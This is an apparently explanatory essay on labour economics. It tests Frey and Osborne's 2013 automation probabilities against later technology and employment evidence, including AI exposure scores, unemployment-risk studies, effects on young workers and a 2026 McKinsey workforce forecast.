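Average job tenure, adjusted for workers' ages, also fell more in riskier occupations, by about one extra month over the seven years for each additional 10 percentage points of risk. At that rate, tenure would have fallen about five months more in the riskiest group than in the least risky. The effect was stronger for older workers. Slow-growing occupations normally hire fewer people, which tends to lengthen average tenure, so the fall may mean that more of the established workers were leaving.

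Less-educated workers were the most exposed to automation. In 2012, 74 percent of them worked in the riskier half of the occupation groups, compared with 13 percent of highly educated workers. Their employment rate still kept pace with that of other workers, largely because their numbers fell along with the number of jobs open to them. Their share of the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points on average. Those who remained became more concentrated in risky work, and the share working in the six riskiest occupations rose by 5.9 percent.

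## Which technical judgements held, and what newer forecasts add

Employment figures can't show whether Frey and Osborne judged the technology correctly, because an occupation can keep its workers long after machines become able to do the work. Compared with the machines of late 2026, their 2013 scores look more accurate for driving than for building work, and least accurate for some of the intellectual work they rated safest.

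The Oxford group labelled taxi driving fully automatable, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities. This only partly supports the label, which meant that the equipment of 2013 could do the whole job. The cars needed years of further engineering, and they still work only in certain areas and can't help a passenger with heavy bags.

Frey and Osborne gave roofers a 0.90 probability of automation and dishwashers 0.77, but people still do most of this work. Dishwashing machines have existed for decades, yet someone has to scrape the plates, load the racks and put everything away. Roofers handle loose materials on slopes that differ from house to house. Both jobs depend on perception and manipulation, so Frey and Osborne's theory that these skills are bottlenecks to automation again looks more accurate than their probabilities.

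Frey and Osborne gave writers a score of 0.04 and mathematicians 0.05, far below roofers. That order is hard to defend now that AI systems can write competent prose on almost any subject and have proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. These abilities don't cover either job in full, since writers also interview people and many mathematicians teach.

Five occupations chosen for contrast can't give a success rate for 702 scores, but a broader measure shows the same pattern. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) averaged ratings of how many of an occupation's tasks large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, could affect. Of the 22 broad occupational groups, construction had the lowest exposure score (0.069) and computing and mathematics the highest (0.741). These ratings leave out robots, so they are little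 evidence of whether a machine could ever fix a roof.

### The 2023 reappraisal

Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They kept their bottlenecks to automation but conceded that those for creative and social work had weakened somewhat. Their article *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (2023) gives a shorter version of the argument.

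On work that requires social skills, Frey and Osborne accepted that AI could handle much of what people do through a screen, and expected this to make meeting in person more valuable. They argued that if AI writes everyone's love letters, the first date matters more. They also thought companies would hesitate to trust AI with long-standing relationships while it still made things up, as Meyer (2023) reported in *‘Generative AI is not yet an automation technology’*.

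On creative work, Frey and Osborne accepted that AI could imitate Shakespeare, but only because Shakespeare's works already exist. They thought AI did best where the goal was clear, such as a high score in a video game, and saw no obvious goal to give a machine meant to produce something new. Frey told Meyer to expect "sequels rather than breakthroughs" from AI.

Frey and Osborne expected people to stay involved because someone still had to write the prompt, choose among the outputs, check the facts and edit the text. They did not expect this to change soon without a major breakthrough, because language models had already been trained on much of the text on the internet, many people expected progress in chips to slow around 2025, and training took a lot of energy. They declined to give a new figure to replace their 47 percent estimate.

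Of Frey and Osborne's technical judgements, the expected slowdown has held up worst. Frank and colleagues cite evidence that the length of task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and about every three months since 2024. They also note that progress sped up after the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Frey and Osborne could count these models as the breakthrough they had allowed for, but their expectation would then be very hard to refute.

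Frey and Osborne's view of creativity has held up somewhat better, but not well. AI has produced many new proofs, which are breakthroughs in the ordinary sense. Mathematics fits their point about clear goals, since a proof either works or doesn't, but they were wrong to assume that original work rarely has such a goal. Deciding which problems are worth solving is closer to what they had in mind, and AI's success at proofs doesn't show that it can do this.

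People still supervise AI's work, though less closely than in 2023. AI agents now carry out long jobs without a prompt for each step, so the description of a person editing every output is out of date. But people still have to check the work of an agent that succeeds half the time at its longest tasks. The claim about meeting in person has held up, although nothing has tested it severely so far.

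Frey and Osborne also expected less-skilled workers to benefit most, because AI would lift them to an average standard. Experiments support this for well-specified tasks. Frank and colleagues cite output gains of roughly 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in real workplaces, with the largest gains among less experienced workers. Frey and Osborne thought that if AI made jobs easier to enter, wages could fall, as they did for taxi drivers when Uber arrived. There is little sign of that yet. Danish researchers found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings, and a US study found small wage gains.

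More recently, Frey explained in an interview with Partridge (2026), *Carl Benedikt Frey*, why new technology, including AI, does not necessarily raise productivity. In an article listed on Social Europe's author page, *Carl Benedikt Frey*, he expects AI to raise productivity less than the computer revolution did, because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. If Frey is right, AI should also displace fewer workers, since an employer can produce as much with fewer people only if each produces more.

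### Why capability need not cut jobs

Employers may take years to adopt a machine that can do a task. In a March 2026 study, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of authorising drug refills. Researchers had judged that a language model could do this task at least twice as fast, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal limits, special software and the need for human checks can delay adoption.

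Frank and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI could do. The employers had underestimated how much white-collar work AI could automate, and they raised their estimates. But they did not change their hiring plans, because they expected higher productivity, new roles and more training.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs. The remaining tasks may limit output. In one model that Anthropic cites, employment might not respond until AI has reached every task in a job.

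Demand can also grow enough to offset the saving in labour. The basic relation is:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

If AI raises output per worker by 25 percent, the quantity sold also has to grow by 25 percent to keep the same number of workers. Growth of 30 percent would raise employment by 4 percent (1.30 ÷ 1.25 = 1.04), while growth of only 10 percent would reduce it by 12 percent (1.10 ÷ 1.25 = 0.88).

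How much sales grow depends partly on how buyers respond to lower prices, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand, ε. In the simplest case, labour is the only cost and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers, so the price falls by 20 percent (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80). If ε is constant, sales are multiplied by 1.25^ε and employment by 1.25^(ε − 1). Employment therefore grows when ε is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In the two examples, ε is about 1.18 and 0.43. A score based on an occupation's tasks contains no information about ε.

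The core white-collar sectors of the US economy have kept growing but have lost jobs since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute (*Axios Macro*, 2026), which studies the labour market. The institute attributes the job losses to companies correcting excessive hiring during the pandemic and streamlining their operations, as well as to automation.

### A test on unemployment claims

Total employment can also hide job losses. If a bank replaces some of its staff with people who have different skills, its headcount may rise while the former staff look for work. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) therefore tested Frey and Osborne's score and others on unemployment insurance records from 2010 to 2020. They defined their measure as:

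unemployment risk = benefit recipients ÷ (benefit recipients + employed workers)

They calculated it for each broad occupational group in each state and month, which gave about 140,000 observations. They then measured how much of the variation in unemployment risk different models could explain:

| Model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's score alone | 0.1% |
| Best single score (Arntz and colleagues) | 10.7% |
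| All exposure scores together | 29.8% |
| Controls alone | 57.4% |
| Controls and all exposure scores | 75.5% |

Adding the scores to a model that already controlled for education, skills, state, year and month explained a further 18.1 percentage points of the variation in unemployment risk. In the last model, which holds the other scores constant, a higher automation probability from Frey and Osborne went with lower unemployment risk, the opposite of what one might expect. The scores overlap, so this coefficient means little by itself.

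Frank and colleagues interpret the improvement as evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, though they say their study does not establish causation. Even with that caveat, the interpretation seems too strong. One of the scores rates exposure to large language models, which hardly any workplace used between 2010 and 2020, so the models can't have caused a link between that score and unemployment in those years. The study also combines a dozen scores to describe only about 22 occupational groups, so together the scores may pick up lasting differences between the groups that the controls miss, such as the large seasonal swings in construction.

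The test also puts Frey and Osborne's scores at a disadvantage. It averages hundreds of occupation scores into broad groups, which removes most of their detail, and it uses unemployment claims, which miss jobs that disappear when employers don't replace people who leave. The scores did somewhat better at predicting changes in skills. Across about 700 occupations, Frank and colleagues found that those with higher automation probabilities saw more change in the skills they required. This fits the idea that automation often changes a job without eliminating it.

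### How the newer scores differ

Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do everything in an occupation. Most newer exposure scores rate each task separately and use a lower standard. In a widely used version, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. A high score may therefore mean that AI will help a worker get more done, or that it might replace the worker.

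Anthropic added data on what people use Claude for. Its "observed exposure" measure includes a task only if a language model could speed it up and Claude users do it often enough at work. Anthropic gives full weight to tasks that Claude fully automates and half weight to tasks where it assists a person, then averages these weights by the time workers spend on each task. For example, if workers spend half their time on a task that Claude automates and a quarter on one where it assists, the exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 62.5 percent.

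Language models could do much more work than they are used for. In computing and mathematical occupations, they could speed up 94 percent of tasks, but observed exposure was only 33 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers had no measured exposure, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers. The measure leaves out robots and other companies' AI, so it understates total automation.

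These scores are highest for quite different people from those most at risk in the 2013 forecast. Frey and Osborne found that wages and education were lower in jobs with a higher probability of automation. Anthropic found that the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more on average than those with no exposure, and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree.

Anthropic also compared its scores with official US job projections for 2024 to 2034. For each additional 10 percentage points of exposure, projected job growth was 0.6 points lower. The scores and projections agree only weakly, and this doesn't show that either is right.

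### Exposed jobs since 2022

So far there is little evidence that AI has raised unemployment among exposed workers. Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of US workers with those with no exposure, and found that the gap between their unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. It estimated that its method could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point, so it could have missed smaller effects.

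Anthropic's results for young people were less reassuring. People aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic found no such fall among older workers. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found other work or returned to education.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI, but these findings don't simply repeat the company's public warnings. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. TechInformed attributes the study to the Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that McCrory still saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market in July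 2026.

Some exposed jobs had begun to weaken before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In their 2026 paper, Frank and colleagues used the same measure of unemployment risk as the 2025 study, with data up to October 2025. Workers in exposed occupations normally have a lower risk of unemployment than others, but this advantage started to shrink in early 2022, as interest rates rose. Once the researchers allowed rates to affect exposed occupations differently, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. Without that adjustment, they would have found a large and apparently significant effect of AI.

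Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Before ChatGPT appeared, graduates from 2021 and 2022 were already entering jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates. Higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring boom and a US tax change that raised the cost of employing software developers came at about the right time to help explain the decline. They don't claim to know which of these mattered most.

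This timing is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not start the decline, but AI could still have deepened it later. Interest rates stayed high for much of the time AI was spreading, so their effects are hard to separate. Unemployment claims also miss many new graduates, who often can't claim benefits.

The best evidence that AI has affected employment comes from young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records up to mid-2026 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than they would otherwise have expected. Slower hiring explained the gap, which remained when they excluded technology firms and adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates. However, Frank and colleagues point out that the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, so part of it may reflect a weak job market for graduates in general. Data linking individual workers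 to their employers' actual use of AI would provide better evidence.

A count of missing white-collar jobs has the same difficulty. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. They name AI as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

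The size of the gap depends on assuming that the earlier trend would have continued. The report's figures on job advertisements are a little more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed across the whole economy. But industries that adopt AI early may differ from others in many ways, including how much they hired during the pandemic.

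None of these studies tests the 2013 scores directly. If AI turns out to explain much of the weakness, that would support Frey and Osborne's view that machine learning would spread beyond routine work, but it would count against many of their individual scores, because they rated most professional work as safe.

### A newer forecast

*Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need new jobs. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how this affects the demand for labour. Frey and Osborne left both factors out of their 47 percent figure. McKinsey's range is therefore easier to compare with future employment, although it too rests on assumptions that may prove wrong.

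Ramírez and colleagues expect the declines mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transport and logistics, much as Frey and Osborne did in 2013. They also think the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, with much of the growth in health care, management and construction. Construction includes roofing, which Frey and Osborne gave a 0.90 probability of automation.
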